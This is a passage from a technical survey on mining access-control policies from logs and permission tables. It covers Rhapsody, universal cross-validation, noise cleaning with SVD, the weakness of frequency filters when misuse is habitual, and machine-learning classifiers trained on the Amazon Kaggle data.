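3. *Remove the longer duplicates.* If two remaining rules grant exactly the same requests, keep the shorter one.

In the example, five rules remain: all engineers, French engineers, US engineers, French managers and French secretaries. Two of them are redundant, so an optional last step picks rules by weighted relative accuracy until they cover all the allowed requests. This leaves rules for engineers, French managers and French secretaries. Together they allow 20 users, four of whom are US engineers with no allowed request in the log. They don't allow the French technicians or the US secretaries.

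Cotrini Jimenez proves that the three stages output a rule if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It covers at least T possible requests.
- It covers no request that the log shows as refused.
- Its reliability is at least K.
- No shorter rule with a reliability of at least K grants the same requests.

Greedy miners, which build a rule one condition at a time, can miss a good rule whose conditions look poor individually. Rhapsody can't miss such a rule because it lists all the candidates, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Cotrini Jimenez considers this acceptable because access-control data usually have fewer than 20 attributes, and Rhapsody finished every test within 24 hours.

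The guarantee covers only the log, which doesn't contain the intended policy. The condition on refusals is especially strict. Ben's one refused request, caused by an unfinished account, would eliminate the rule that nursing staff may read charts. The method also requires that no request is both allowed and refused in the log. If the system refused a US engineer's request on Monday and allowed the same request on Friday, somebody has to decide which entry to keep. Keeping Monday's would eliminate the engineer rule.

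Mining also can't produce a separate rule for a permission that few people need. In the experiments, the best value for T was around 1% of all possible requests. For one permission in a company of 12,000 users, that is 120 users, so a permission that only 50 people need can't get its own rule. Most permissions in Molloy's large company had fewer than ten holders each. An administrator would have to handle many of these as exceptions, unless a broader rule spanning several permissions covered them.

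### Testing on requests that nobody made

Even with a good measure for choosing rules, the analyst must still set T and K. Analysts usually do this by cross-validation, mining a policy from one part of the log and scoring it on the rest. Cross-validation fails on a sparse log for the same reason that confidence does. Cotrini Jimenez describes a decision tree that learns the rules "all French users" and "all engineers" from part of the example log. The tree decides every request in the other part correctly, because no French technician appears in either part.

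*Universal cross-validation* also takes account of the requests outside the log. It splits the allowed and refused requests into training and test sets, as before. The miner gets the training sets and the list of all possible requests. The true and false positive rates come from the test sets in the usual way, but precision changes:

precision = allowed test requests that the policy grants / all requests that the policy grants outside the training sets

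Every grant that doesn't match a test request lowers precision, even if the log contains no decision on it. The analyst combines precision and the true positive rate into an F1 score, and can give sensitive permissions more weight.

Suppose that 12 of the example's 16 allowed requests are used for training and the other four for testing, and that eight of the 24 other US users are secretaries. All three policies below grant the four test requests and none of the refused requests, so ordinary cross-validation gives all three a perfect score.

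| Policy | Users allowed | Grants outside training | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French users and all engineers | 24 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Rhapsody's three rules | 20 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Intended policy | 28 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Universal cross-validation correctly ranks Rhapsody's policy above the one that lets in the technicians, but it ranks the intended policy last because the log has no evidence for its eight grants to US secretaries. Cotrini Jimenez accepts this kind of result, arguing in the thesis that a miner should lose points for granting access without evidence even when that access turns out to be right, since the grant could only have been a guess.

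According to Bekker and Davis, counting every unlogged request as a mistake is the simplest and most naive assumption in PU learning. If all permitted requests have the same chance of appearing in the log, ranking requests by g still puts them in the right order, because g is then p multiplied by a constant. The US secretaries are a case where the chances differ.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Suppose an organization permits 1,000 requests and the log contains 100 of them, 80 for training and 20 for testing. A perfect policy permits 920 requests outside the training set, but only 20 of those are in the test set, so its precision is about 2% and its F1 is 0.04. Universal cross-validation can compare policies mined from the same log, but scores of 0.5 on one log and 0.1 on another are little help in judging which policy is better.

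### Results on four case studies

Cotrini Jimenez tested Rhapsody on four instances from the Kaggle log, seven from the UCI log, the data from the ETH lab and five invented organizations. In the invented organizations, each user and each permission had one attribute, and all users except those with one particular attribute value could use every permission.

The competing methods were Xu and Stoller's log miner, a decision-tree learner, APRIORI-SD, and CN2, which learns rules one at a time. Each method ran five times per instance, training on 80% of the log. The researchers tried different settings for each and kept the policy with the highest F1 score among those with a false positive rate below 5%.

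- *Xu and Stoller's miner* had an F1 score of 0 in most cases and ran out of time on the ETH data.
- *APRIORI-SD* allowed fewer than 40% of the legitimate test requests at the invented organizations, while Rhapsody allowed nearly all of them. With looser settings, APRIORI-SD's false positive rate rose above 10%.
- *The decision trees and CN2* produced long policies. On the Kaggle instances, CN2's were at least twice as long as Rhapsody's and the trees' were ten times as long. CN2 didn't finish on the UCI and ETH data.
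- *Rhapsody* had one of the highest F1 scores on almost every instance, and in most cases its policies allowed over 80% of the legitimate test requests.

The poor result for Xu and Stoller's miner is unsurprising, because they designed it for logs that contain most of the permissions in use.

Universal cross-validation also chose better settings than ordinary cross-validation. In 80% of cases, the policy it selected scored at least as high on F1 as the one ordinary cross-validation selected, and in most cases the improvement was at least 30%. This held for all the miners. But the F1 score in this comparison appears to be the new one, which counts grants outside the log. If so, universal cross-validation had an advantage, because it selected policies by the same measure used to evaluate them.

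The experiments don't show whether Rhapsody's policies match what organizations want, because no test had both a sparse log and a known intended policy. The real logs come without an intended policy, and the logs of the invented organizations contain about half of all possible requests, far above the 10% limit for a sparse log.

### Filling the gaps with the simplest policy

A missing entry lowers a rule's confidence. Zhang and Fong (2023), in *Mining Domain-Based Policies*, instead treat it as a "don't care", which the miner may fill in as allowed or denied. They study networks whose devices can both send and receive requests. A domain is a group of devices with identical access, and the policy states which domains may send which kinds of message to which others. The miner looks for a way to fill the gaps that needs the fewest domains.

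Grouping devices under as few labels as possible is easy with a complete log. Two devices belong together if swapping one for the other changes no decision, and an algorithm can check every pair in polynomial time. With an incomplete log, the problem is NP-complete. Zhang and Fong prove this by translating a known hard problem into it, coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. They also consider policies that give each device one label as a sender and another as a receiver, which can reduce the number of labels, but the problem stays NP-complete. In practice, they solve it by encoding it for a general-purpose optimization program.

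The preference for simplicity can turn a gap into a permission. Suppose the log of a smart home has these entries:

| Message | Thermostat | Camera | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub sends an update to the device | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Device sends a report to the hub | allowed | – | refused |

The thermostat and the camera both differ from the lamp, so any solution with the fewest domains puts them in the same domain. The camera can then send reports to the hub, although it has never tried and nobody has approved it. If the camera's update were also missing from the log, the camera could join either the thermostat or the lamp without adding a domain. The solver's choice would then determine the camera's permissions for no reason connected to security.

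Zhang and Fong justify choosing the fewest domains by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, and note that this is common practice in policy mining. This preference is a reasonable guide if the organization designed its network around a few types of device. Unlike reliability, though, it has no safeguard for a group of requests without evidence.

### Refusing where the log has no evidence

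In a thesis, Cotrini Jimenez recommends that a miner refuse any sizable group of requests that doesn't appear in the log. The reason is the same as for default deny. Users report wrong denials, but a wrong grant can remain until somebody abuses it. Cotrini Jimenez cites Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995 after an employee made unauthorized investments, and also argues that requests missing from the log must be rare, so refusing them shouldn't create much work.

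Let q be the probability that the organization intends to allow the access, D the cost of wrongly denying it and G the expected cost of wrongly granting it. Refusing is better if:

q × D < (1 − q) × G

A rare request can be urgent, so D can be large even when a wrong denial affects few requests. The argument from rarity overlooks this. A nurse may open the emergency drug cabinet only once in five years, but the harm from refusing that request doesn't depend on how rare it is. G, by contrast, is close to zero for a staff newsletter, so refusing new readers protects almost nothing. A log contains some evidence about q and the frequency of requests, but none about the harm that a wrong denial or a wrong grant would do.

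When the current system already blocks a request, its rarity in the log is weak evidence that people rarely need the access. The intended policy allows the US secretaries access, but the implemented policy denies it, and none of them has requested it. They might rarely need it. They might also know that the system would refuse them and ask a French colleague to do the task, in which case the log would show the colleague's request but not the secretaries' need.

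If the new policy keeps refusing the secretaries, the error can become harder to correct. Suppose one of them finally asks for access and the system refuses. Unless an administrator corrects the decision before the organization runs Rhapsody again, the log will contain a refusal that eliminates the rule "all secretaries", even though the system refused only because it lacked evidence for allowing access.

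That wrongful refusals are easier to notice than excess permissions is still a reasonable argument, since even the secretaries can complain. But complaints help only if administrators respond to them well. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that 38.1% of the cases it examined ended with a security misconfiguration. Many of these came from trial and error by administrators who had misunderstood why access was refused. *Multiview*, which presents a tool for diagnosing such refusals, warns that fixes that grant too much may go unnoticed until somebody exploits them.

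Administrators can therefore reintroduce some of the wrong grants that a cautious miner avoids when they repair the policy. For example, if one secretary complains and the administrator opens the permission to all US staff, US managers and technicians get it too. Asking a reviewer about each unsupported group before deployment would avoid some of these hurried fixes, if the reviewer knows what the organization intends.

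## Noise removal and past misuse in the log

Some requests in a log succeeded when they should have been denied, and a miner that treats every entry as correct turns those mistakes into rules. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* illustrates this with a table of four users and five permissions that needs two roles. After the researchers flip four of the table's 20 cells, an exact miner needs three roles, and the third combines a proper permission with one that two users hold by mistake. Anyone who later joins that role also gets the mistaken permission.

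### Wrong, missing and merely unusual permissions

Molloy uses the word "noise" for errors and also for correct permissions that don't suit roles. That makes three groups:

- *Permissions wrongly held.* Many are left over from an earlier job, like Dev's access to charts. The risk is greatest if the old and new jobs include permissions that no one person should combine, such as entering a payment and approving it.
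- *Permissions wrongly missing.* Like Ben at first, an employee who is new to the organization or to a project lacks access that the work requires.
- *Legitimate exceptions.* The employee should have the permission, but so few people share it that a role for it would be pointless.

An administrator should revoke wrongly held permissions, grant missing ones and leave exceptions alone. But a wrongly held permission and an exception can both appear in the table as an isolated 1. Molloy distinguishes them by weighing the risk of granting a permission against the organization's trust in the user. If a grant has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak costing $5,000, the expected harm is $5, and the administrator has to decide whether the user's trustworthiness and need outweigh it. The table contains none of this information. Molloy also warns that an administrator who removes surplus permissions too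 aggressively will probably remove needed ones too.

Xu and Stoller also consider errors in the attribute data. If the clinic's personnel database still lists Dev as a nurse, his chart access looks proper. If it doesn't list a real nurse as a nurse, her access looks like a mistake. Their miner reports suspicious permissions without identifying the cause, so an analyst has to find out whether the permission is wrong, the attribute is wrong or the report is a false alarm.

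### Cleaning the table before mining it

Molloy separates cleaning from mining so that an administrator can approve the corrections once and then run an exact role miner on the result. A miner that drops mismatches as it goes gives the administrator less control. If it uses any randomness, it may drop different permissions on each run, so approving one result doesn't make the next one safe.

The cleaning step approximates the user-permission table X by a simpler one:

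X ≈ A × Bᵀ

A has one row per user, B has one row per permission, and both have k columns. Each column works like a role that users and permissions can belong to by degrees, so the entries are ordinary numbers instead of 0s and 1s. When k is small, the product can only reproduce patterns that many rows share. For any given k, a standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the approximation with the smallest sum of squared differences from X. The full procedure is:

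1. Choose k and compute the approximation.
2. Turn every value above a threshold, such as 0.5, into a 1 and every other value into a 0.
3. List the cells that differ from the original table.
4. Let an administrator accept or reject each proposed change.
5. Mine roles from the corrected table.

Suppose a billing office has ten clerks, who all hold the same three billing permissions. Some of them used to be nurses and still have access to patient charts, which the clinic forbids. With k = 1, the approximate values for the billing permissions all stay between 0.88 and 1.08. The values for chart access depend on how many clerks have it:

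| Clerks with leftover chart access | Value for these clerks | Value for the other clerks | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | remove it from the one clerk |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.41 | remove it from all four |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.49 | none |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.57 | grant it to the other four |

The method works as intended for a single leftover permission, but once six clerks have the same one, it proposes opening patient charts to the four who were never nurses. With k = 2, the approximation reproduces the table exactly and flags nothing, however many clerks have the leftover permission. Molloy acknowledges that the table of users and permissions alone cannot reveal an error that forms a strong pattern.

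An administrator who knows roughly how many errors the table contains can pick the smallest k that changes no more cells than that. Otherwise, Molloy suggests raising k one step at a time and stopping when the next step changes very little, for example less than 0.1% of the number of filled cells.

The procedure can also fill gaps in a table built from a log, but entering every unknown cell as a 0 would bias the approximation toward denying access. Molloy therefore gives unknown cells no weight when measuring how well the approximation fits.

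### How much cleaning helps

Molloy tested the methods on four artificial tables, where the correct permissions were known. The added errors included about five wrongly held permissions for every missing one, and hit some users and permissions more often than others. The algorithms got the total number of errors in advance. These are the average numbers of wrong cells left after cleaning:

| Table | Errors added | Left by SVD | Left by MAC | Left by the δ method |
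|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 236 | 55 | 227 | 467 |
| ERBAC | 888 | 9 | 342 | 1,756 |
| Random | 687 | 12 | 818 | 1,341 |
| Tree | 236 | 26 | 35 | 471 |

SVD removed between 77% and 99% of the errors. Related methods that allow only non-negative numbers did about as well on most of the tables. The δ method, which looks for the fewest roles that reproduce the table with at most δ cells changed, roughly doubled the errors. Changing the same number of cells at random would have a similar effect, since nearly all the changes would alter correct cells.

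The poor results for MAC, the probabilistic role miner, seem to contradict Streich and colleagues' finding that it is very robust to noise. Molloy limited each user to two roles because the unrestricted version took too long, and this limit may have hurt MAC's results where users actually had more than two. Even with the limit, MAC took 5,715 seconds on the Random table, compared with 0.02 seconds for SVD. Molloy concludes that MAC suits tables with a few large, dense groups better than the sparse tables typical of access control.

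The figures for SVD depend heavily on knowing the number of errors. When Molloy instead chose k by a common rule of thumb, keeping only the patterns with a singular value of at least 1, the method deleted 3,350 of about 4,200 permissions from the Tree table. An administrator would notice that, but would find it harder to catch a smaller loss, such as the 216 permissions the rule deleted from the University table.

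The errors in real tables aren't labeled, so Molloy hid 20% of the cells in three such tables and measured how well each method predicted the hidden values. The area under the curve was between 0.95 and 0.999, though some of the hidden values may have been errors.

In a company with over 3,000 employees, knowing a user's department reduced the prediction error by 25%, and knowing their manager reduced it by 20%. Last name, which had seemed the most informative attribute, reduced it by only 8.5%.

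A little noise greatly increases the number of mined roles. In the Random table, a miner that tries to minimize the number of roles found 40 in the clean data, 240 after Molloy added 1% noise, and 595 at 4%. Cleaning the 4% version reduced the count to 84. HierarchicalMiner, which can leave stray permissions outside any role, found 43 roles in the clean data, 113 with noise, and 62 after cleaning. The table has 500 users and 100 permissions, so one role per permission would have covered it with 100 roles. Some of the jump to 595 must therefore come from the miner's heuristic rather than the noise.

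Molloy also compared the roles themselves, pairing each role from the clean table with at most one from the noisy table to minimize the total difference. The difference between two paired roles is the share of their combined permissions that only one of them has. It averaged 0.50 for the role-minimizing miner and 0.16 for HierarchicalMiner. This supports leaving some permissions as exceptions, since a miner that has to reproduce every cell fits its roles to the errors too.

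Cleaning can also erase real roles. At 10% noise, the role-minimizing miner produced 8 roles from the cleaned University table, compared with 17 from the original data.

### Treating errors as random flips

*Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* reports much better results for the δ method than Molloy does. The two studies apparently used different procedures. Molloy ran the method 1,000 times and kept the result with the fewest roles, while the earlier paper uses a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the role covering the most uncovered permissions until few enough are left. Because this algorithm never grants a permission that the table lacks, it can drop wrongly held permissions but can't restore missing ones.

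The paper measures noise relative to the filled cells, because most access tables are nearly empty. If 2,000 users and 500 permissions have only 4,000 filled cells, flipping 1% of all cells would change 10,000, more than twice the number that were filled. The researchers generated small tables with 100 or 200 users and 200 permissions and added between 1% and 30% noise. The F1 score peaked when δ matched the true noise level. It fell when δ was set higher, because the miner started dropping legitimate permissions too.

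In almost all of nine real tables, where nobody knew the errors, about 40% of the roles were enough to cover 90% of the permissions. The researchers suggest that the remaining permissions are more likely to be errors, or at least deserve individual inspection. Inspecting them is safer, because they would include Carla's authority to approve refunds.

The paper answers the objection that real errors aren't random by arguing that a random model is realistic for an organization with no roles or earlier policy. This is unconvincing, because such an organization still moves people between departments in groups, and an administrator in a hurry may still set up a new employee by copying a colleague's permissions. Both habits repeat the same error many times.

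### Dropping weak rules

Attribute miners usually remove noise at the level of rules. Xu and Stoller's miner leaves out every rule whose quality falls below a threshold and reports the permissions that only those rules covered as suspected errors. In a log, they argue, the discarded permissions should be ones that people rarely use. One of their proposed measures is therefore the average frequency of the permissions that a rule grants:

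frequency score = (sum of the frequencies of all permissions the rule grants) / (number of permissions the rule grants)

A permission's frequency is its share of all log entries. Xu and Stoller describe how to test the filter by adding improper permissions to artificial logs, but leave the experiments to future work.

Four years later, Bui, Stoller and Li ran such tests in *Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Incomplete and Noisy Data*, but added the errors to lists of permissions instead of logs. Their miner produces relationship-based rules and handles missing and excess permissions separately. To allow for missing permissions, it keeps a rule if the fraction of the rule's permissions absent from the data is at most α. To filter out excess permissions, it drops a rule if its quality, the number of permissions it newly covers divided by its size, is below a threshold τ.

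In their worked example of help desk operators and customers' work orders, the correct rule grants three permissions, one of which is missing from the data. The algorithm keeps the rule only if α is at least one third. The data also give one operator improper access to a customer's work order. This permission ends up in a rule of size 6 with a quality of 1/6, so a slightly higher τ removes it. But if the operator had improper access to six of that customer's work orders, the same rule would cover all six and have a quality of 1. Permissions left over from an old job tend to come in groups like this.

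To test noise removal, Bui and colleagues changed the permissions granted by seven known policies, adding five improper ones for every one they removed. Averaged over three noise levels, the mined policies had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals. The overlap between the errors the miner flagged and the actual errors was 0.98 for improper permissions and 0.96 for missing ones. An alternative that penalizes unlogged permissions gradually, as Xu and Stoller's rule score does, reached only 0.73 for missing ones. Bui and colleagues explain that the goal is to add the right permissions rather than as few as possible.

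These results are strong for the kind of errors the researchers added. They assumed that improper permissions come from individual administrative mistakes and so fit no concise rule, and they generated the errors accordingly. They also tuned the thresholds by hand to show what an experienced user could achieve.

In separate tests on incomplete data, similarity stayed above 0.93 when at least 70% of the permissions were present. They added no improper permissions in these tests because they expected logs to contain relatively few. They also tried Rhapsody, the miner for sparse logs, on a university policy with 80% of its permissions in the log. They estimated that Rhapsody would need more than 24 hours, while Xu and Stoller's miner recovered the policy perfectly in under a second. On a much smaller version of the policy, Rhapsody took 3.7 hours and reached a similarity of 0.65, but the Rhapsody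 implementation they had could not express conditions that relate a user to a resource.

Some methods have no filter for wrong entries. Zhang and Fong trust every entry in the log, so a single wrong one can affect a device it doesn't involve. In the smart home, only the lamp's refused update separates the lamp from the camera. If a faulty setting on the lamp had let that update through, the camera could be placed in either domain, and its permission to send reports would depend on chance.

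### When misuse is the common pattern

All these filters keep whatever is frequent or fits a pattern and flag the rest as suspect. This works if errors are rare and scattered, but if people misuse access regularly, the filters keep the misuse too.

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 users logs 100,000 requests in a month. On one ward, 20 nurses read the records of their current patients, which is allowed. They also routinely look up former patients to see how they are doing, which the hospital forbids but the software allows because nobody set up a restriction. The on-call pharmacist is allowed to open any current patient's record when a ward asks about a dose, and did so three times that month.

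A miner could consider these four rules. The rule score is Xu and Stoller's, with the penalty they use for a log that is 60% complete. The last column is the average number of log entries per permission, which is their frequency score multiplied by the length of the log.

| Rule | Log entries | Permissions granted | Permissions in the log | Rule score | Entries per permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
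| Nurses read records of current patients on their ward | 18,000 | 600 | 600 | 150 | 30 |
| Nurses read records of patients discharged from their ward | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 140 | 4 |
| The pharmacist reads three named records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The pharmacist reads records of all current patients | 3 | 300 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.01 |

The misuse gets nearly as high a rule score as the ward's main task. A threshold of two entries per permission keeps the misuse rule and deletes both versions of the pharmacist's rule. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 preserves the pharmacist's access to three old records, but that access doesn't help with the next call. On either measure, any threshold high enough to remove the misuse also removes the pharmacist's access.

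Scoring the whole policy doesn't help, because the policy with the best score authorizes the misuse and refuses the pharmacist's requests. In Xu and Stoller's policy score, lower is better. With a weight of 1,000 for refused log entries, dropping the rule about discharged patients, which authorizes the misuse, would add 40 points. Keeping it adds about 7 points, with 4 for its length and 3 for the permissions it grants that don't appear in the log. Refusing the pharmacist's three requests adds 0.03 points, while the shorter of the two pharmacist rules would add 3 for its length alone.

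The rule also extends the misuse by granting 200 permissions that the nurses hadn't used and by covering every nurse who joins the ward and every patient who leaves it. Rhapsody's test would probably accept it too. The log shows 80% of its permissions as used, compared with 1% for the pharmacist's general rule, so the nurses' rule would fail only if the 200 unused permissions were concentrated in some sizable group, such as nurses on one shift.

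The list of suspected errors then misleads the reviewer because it contains the pharmacist's three requests and none of the nurses' 4,000. A reviewer who carefully checks every item will recognize the pharmacist's requests as legitimate but will see no sign of the habit on the ward.

A practice that a whole department shares is probably more likely to serve the work than a single odd request is, but frequency can't prove that it does. If 20 nurses open the records of discharged patients every day, their work may well require it, and the written rule may be out of date. Perhaps they need the records for two days after discharge to finish the paperwork. But the log entries would look the same if the nurses were merely curious.

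### Old jobs, shared accounts and intruders

Job changes make patterned errors hard to avoid. Suppose Dev moved from nursing to billing in March. If the miner matches his January requests to his current job title, they count as a billing clerk opening dozens of charts. Xu and Stoller note that the miner can instead use the attributes in effect at the time of each request, so that the January requests are correctly counted as a nurse's. The chart Dev opened after the move still counts as a billing clerk's. If most of the billing office came from nursing and still helps out on busy days, the log gives good statistical support for a rule that gives billing clerks access to charts.

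Mining from logs removes permissions that people have stopped using, which is one of Cotrini Jimenez's arguments for it. Improper access that people still use remains a problem, and the problem grows the more they use it.

When people share an account, the log assigns their actions to the wrong person. Suppose a nurse logs in to the ward's computer for the night shift, and three doctors then enter prescriptions on it. The log shows the nurse prescribing. If this happens on most nights and on several wards, a mining algorithm may produce a rule that lets nurses prescribe, although no nurse has ever done so. Each entry correctly records the account used, but no filter on the log can recover who was at the keyboard.

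An intruder who is active while the organization collects the log can quickly leave a large pattern in it. Someone who steals a records clerk's password and copies 5,000 patient records makes 5,000 entries, far more than the pharmacist, and a short rule that lets records clerks read patient records would cover them all. Frequency filters are designed to remove accidents, so an intruder who knew about the planned mining could defeat them by repeating each request until it passed the threshold.

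Emergency access can also distort a mined policy. Some hospital systems have break-glass access, which lets staff override a refusal if they state a reason, and someone is supposed to check the case afterwards. If the normal rules are too strict for everyday work, staff may use the override every day, and the log fills with successful requests that were meant to be exceptional. A miner that keeps only the user, resource, operation and time can't distinguish these requests from ordinary access, so it may turn the emergency exception into a standing permission that requires neither a reason nor a later check. Excluding all overrides would avoid this, but the miner could then miss a permission that staff need every day. Frequent overrides show that the rules and the work don't match, but an administrator still has to find out which of them should change.

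### A record of practice or evidence of intent

Whether the mined rule about discharged patients is a mistake depends partly on what a log represents. Kumar and colleagues describe logs as the "de facto" policy in use, because they reflect manual changes and old settings that nobody documented. On this view, the rule is correct, since nurses at this hospital do read the records of discharged patients. Cotrini and colleagues call a log an incomplete view of how permissions should be assigned, and say that miners are not meant to replace administrators. The rule would then be a false hypothesis about what the hospital wants.

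In practice the two positions differ less than they seem to. Kumar and colleagues translate the mined rules into plain language so that managers can check them and correct them to match their security goals. This could work quite well for the ward. A manager may never notice a habit spread over 4,000 log entries, but can easily question the sentence "nurses may read the records of discharged patients". Dropped permissions are harder to notice, because a summary of the mined rules wouldn't mention the pharmacist. Adding the list of suspected errors to the summary would cover both cases. Enforcing the mined rules directly is dangerous because they only describe what people do, and no one has decided whether people should be allowed to do it.

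In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe a tool from Amazon Web Services that narrows an existing policy to fit its log. They explicitly assume that the log contains no malicious requests, because developers often run an application in "shadow mode", as a trial, before opening it to users. In their example, an instructor holds a mock run of a course with the teaching assistants, and the tool then tightens the assistants' permissions based on what they used.

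The reason is sound for a rehearsal, where few people take part and the instructor knows what they are supposed to do. It is weaker for a service already in use, and the paper also describes collecting 90 days of requests from a customer's activity logs. The assumption matters because the tool requires the new policy to allow every request in the log, including any made by an intruder. The new policy can never allow more than the old one did, which limits the damage.

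A single bad request can still undo much of the tightening. In the paper's example, three logged requests to use an encryption key came from addresses starting with 10.226, and the new policy accepts only the 65,536 addresses in that range. If an intruder had also used the key once from an address starting with 10.9, the narrowest range with a common prefix that includes all four requests would be every address starting with 10, or about 16.8 million.

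### Evidence from outside the log

Telling the ward's habit apart from proper use requires information from outside the log. Admission and discharge records are the most direct source. Matching the nurses' requests against them would show that all 4,000 concerned patients who had left the ward. The on-call roster and the drug orders could confirm that the pharmacist was on duty and that each of the three patients had a prescription to check. Someone still has to state that a nurse's access should end at discharge, because the admission records only give the dates.

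A written policy or an interview can supply that rule. Coyne's manual role engineering, which starts from what each job requires, takes a lot of work for a whole organization but is practical for one suspicious rule. The ward's manager may share the habit or regard it as harmless, so a privacy officer or the head of another ward would be a more independent person to ask.

Using transfer dates from personnel records, an analyst can find every permission that people kept using after they changed jobs, including those that a whole group kept. Shift schedules and door-badge records can help identify shared accounts by showing that an account's owner was not in the building when the account was used. The analyst can also use reports of known intrusions to decide which accounts and dates to leave out of the log, though these reports don't cover undetected intrusions.

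Comparing groups can also expose a habit, even without a stated policy to check against. If nurses on other wards almost never open the records of discharged patients, this ward stands out, even though its requests look normal next to one another. The comparison fails if the habit is common across the hospital, and it can single out a ward whose work really is different.

Once the hospital has confirmed that a practice is forbidden, an administrator has to add that decision to the miner's input. Bui and colleagues' miners reject any rule that covers a request marked as refused, so the administrator can remove the nurses' 800 improper permissions from the data and mark all 1,000 possible ones as refused. If the administrator marked only one or two, the miner could still produce a narrower rule that avoids them, such as one limited to patients discharged in May. For the pharmacist's access,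 the administrator instead has to add a confirmed rule for all current patients by hand and exempt it from the frequency threshold.

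## Trained classifiers compared with written rules

An administrator can read the mined rule about discharged patients and reject it, but a trained classifier has no written rules to review. Researchers train a model on past decisions, and the access system then uses the model to score each new request and allows the request if its score is above a threshold.

Suppose the clinic trains a classifier on who approves refunds. Each person starts at −3 points and gets 2.5 for working in billing and 1.5 for having joined more than five years ago. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability. Carla has a total of 1 and a probability of 73%, so the system allows her request. A new billing clerk has a total of −0.5 and a probability of 38%, so the system refuses. The classifier uses time since joining as a stand-in for seniority, although nobody defined "senior clerk". But if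 Dev spent six years at the clinic as a nurse before he moved to billing, he gets 73% too. No document at the clinic contains a rule that long-serving billing staff may approve refunds.

### The Amazon challenge

The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2025) found no use of machine learning for access control before 2006. A classifier from that year used login times and passwords to decide whom to admit. Many later studies use a log from a 2013 contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, where Amazon asked contestants to predict which employees' requests the company had granted. Benjamin Solecki, who won with Paul Duan, describes the data in *Amazon*, under the username bensolucky. The data had roughly 30,000 requests for training and 50,000 for testing, with nine columns such as job title, manager and resource. The contest scored models by the area under the curve,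 the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen granted request above a randomly chosen refused one.

The winning code, *amazonaccess* (Duan and Solecki, 2013), averages many models. Duan's part combines five logistic regressions, which add up points as the clinic's classifier does, with nine ensembles of decision trees. Solecki's part adds three more tree ensembles and another logistic regression. Duan's predictions count for two thirds of the result and Solecki's for one third.

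Adding up points for each value cannot capture a permission that depends on a combination of values, such as one for accountants who report to a particular manager. Solecki's logistic regression therefore has a separate input for every combination of two or three values. Most combinations are rare, and Solecki's most important change to the code was to merge the rarest into a few shared inputs. This improves the predictions, but an exception for one small team can end up with the same weight as hundreds of unrelated rare cases.

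Part of the winning method would not carry over to a working system. Solecki's code counts how often each value occurs in the training and test requests together, but such a system has to decide each request before later ones arrive. The contest also scored only the ranking of requests, so the company would still have had to choose the threshold for granting access, which determines how many requests are wrongly granted.

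Later results on the Amazon logs are hard to compare. *Machine Learning in Access Control* reports an accuracy of about 50% for a 2019 study and 92.6% on the Kaggle log for EPDE-ML, a random forest from 2021. Allowing every request would be about 94% accurate on the raw Kaggle log, so neither result is impressive. EPDE-ML's area under the curve, 0.975, is better evidence that it learned something.

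### Deep learning on raw data

Rule miners need attributes, and somebody has to design them. A company might derive the status "platinum" from a customer's joining date, spending and credit history, for example, and then write rules about platinum customers. Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, propose skipping both the attributes and the rules. They train a neural network directly on whatever data the organization's systems hold about users and resources. It decides a request as follows:

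1. The system looks up the data about the user and the resource, such as eight columns for each.
2. It turns each column into a row of 0s with a single 1 that marks the value, and stacks the rows into a grid.
3. The network processes the grid much as it would an image. The researchers tried three designs from image recognition: ResNet, DenseNet and Xception.
4. The last layer outputs one probability for each operation, and the system allows the requested operation if its probability is above 0.5.

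They tested the networks on the two Amazon logs and on eight invented organizations with between 4,500 and 6,000 users. In the harder cases, the permissions depended on up to 13 columns for each user and resource, and the researchers hid up to five of them from every method. Each method learned from 80% of the data, and the remaining 20% gave these results:

| Method | Legitimate requests allowed | Requests wrongly allowed |
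|---|---|---|
| Xu and Stoller's miner | 0–25% | very few |
| Rhapsody | 20–85% | very few |
| EPDE-ML | under 90% on average | 6–23% on the invented data |
| Neural networks | over 95% on most balanced data | under 5% on most balanced data |

On the larger invented organizations, the networks' F1 scores were also 0.03 to 0.09 higher than those of an ordinary random forest. The networks had no clear advantage on the Amazon logs, and they wrongly allowed many requests on the Kaggle log.

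The test setup accounts for part of the gap to Xu and Stoller's miner. Nobi and colleagues used the 2013 version, which is designed for a complete table. When a fifth of the table is missing, that miner treats the missing permissions as refusals and rejects correct rules that would cover them.

The refusals in the invented data are also unusual. According to the researchers' description, the data include a user-resource pair only if some rule allows the user at least one operation on the resource. One of the organizations has 4,500 users and 4,500 resources, but the data include only 10,964 of the roughly 20 million possible pairs. The low rate of wrong grants therefore mainly shows that a network can tell which operations a user may perform on a resource they already have some access to. In a real organization, most of the danger is in the other 99.9% of pairs, where the user should have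 no access at all.

More recent studies have varied the model and the source of its training examples. *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control* (Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints on how attributes depend on one another and compares five kinds of deep network. A deep belief network, an older design, did best throughout. *LLMAC* (2026) trains a language model on requests that a program generates from written policies, each with the correct decision and an explanation that refers to the relevant clause. This method needs a written policy, so it replaces the enforcement of rules but not the work of finding them. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) uses agents built on language models to decide access under "zero trust", an approach that never trusts a request because of an earlier decision.

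### What an organization loses without rules

A manager can read a rule such as "billing staff may approve refunds", but nobody can read a neural network that way. The network can output a decision on one employee's request, but it contains no sentence that covers all similar employees.

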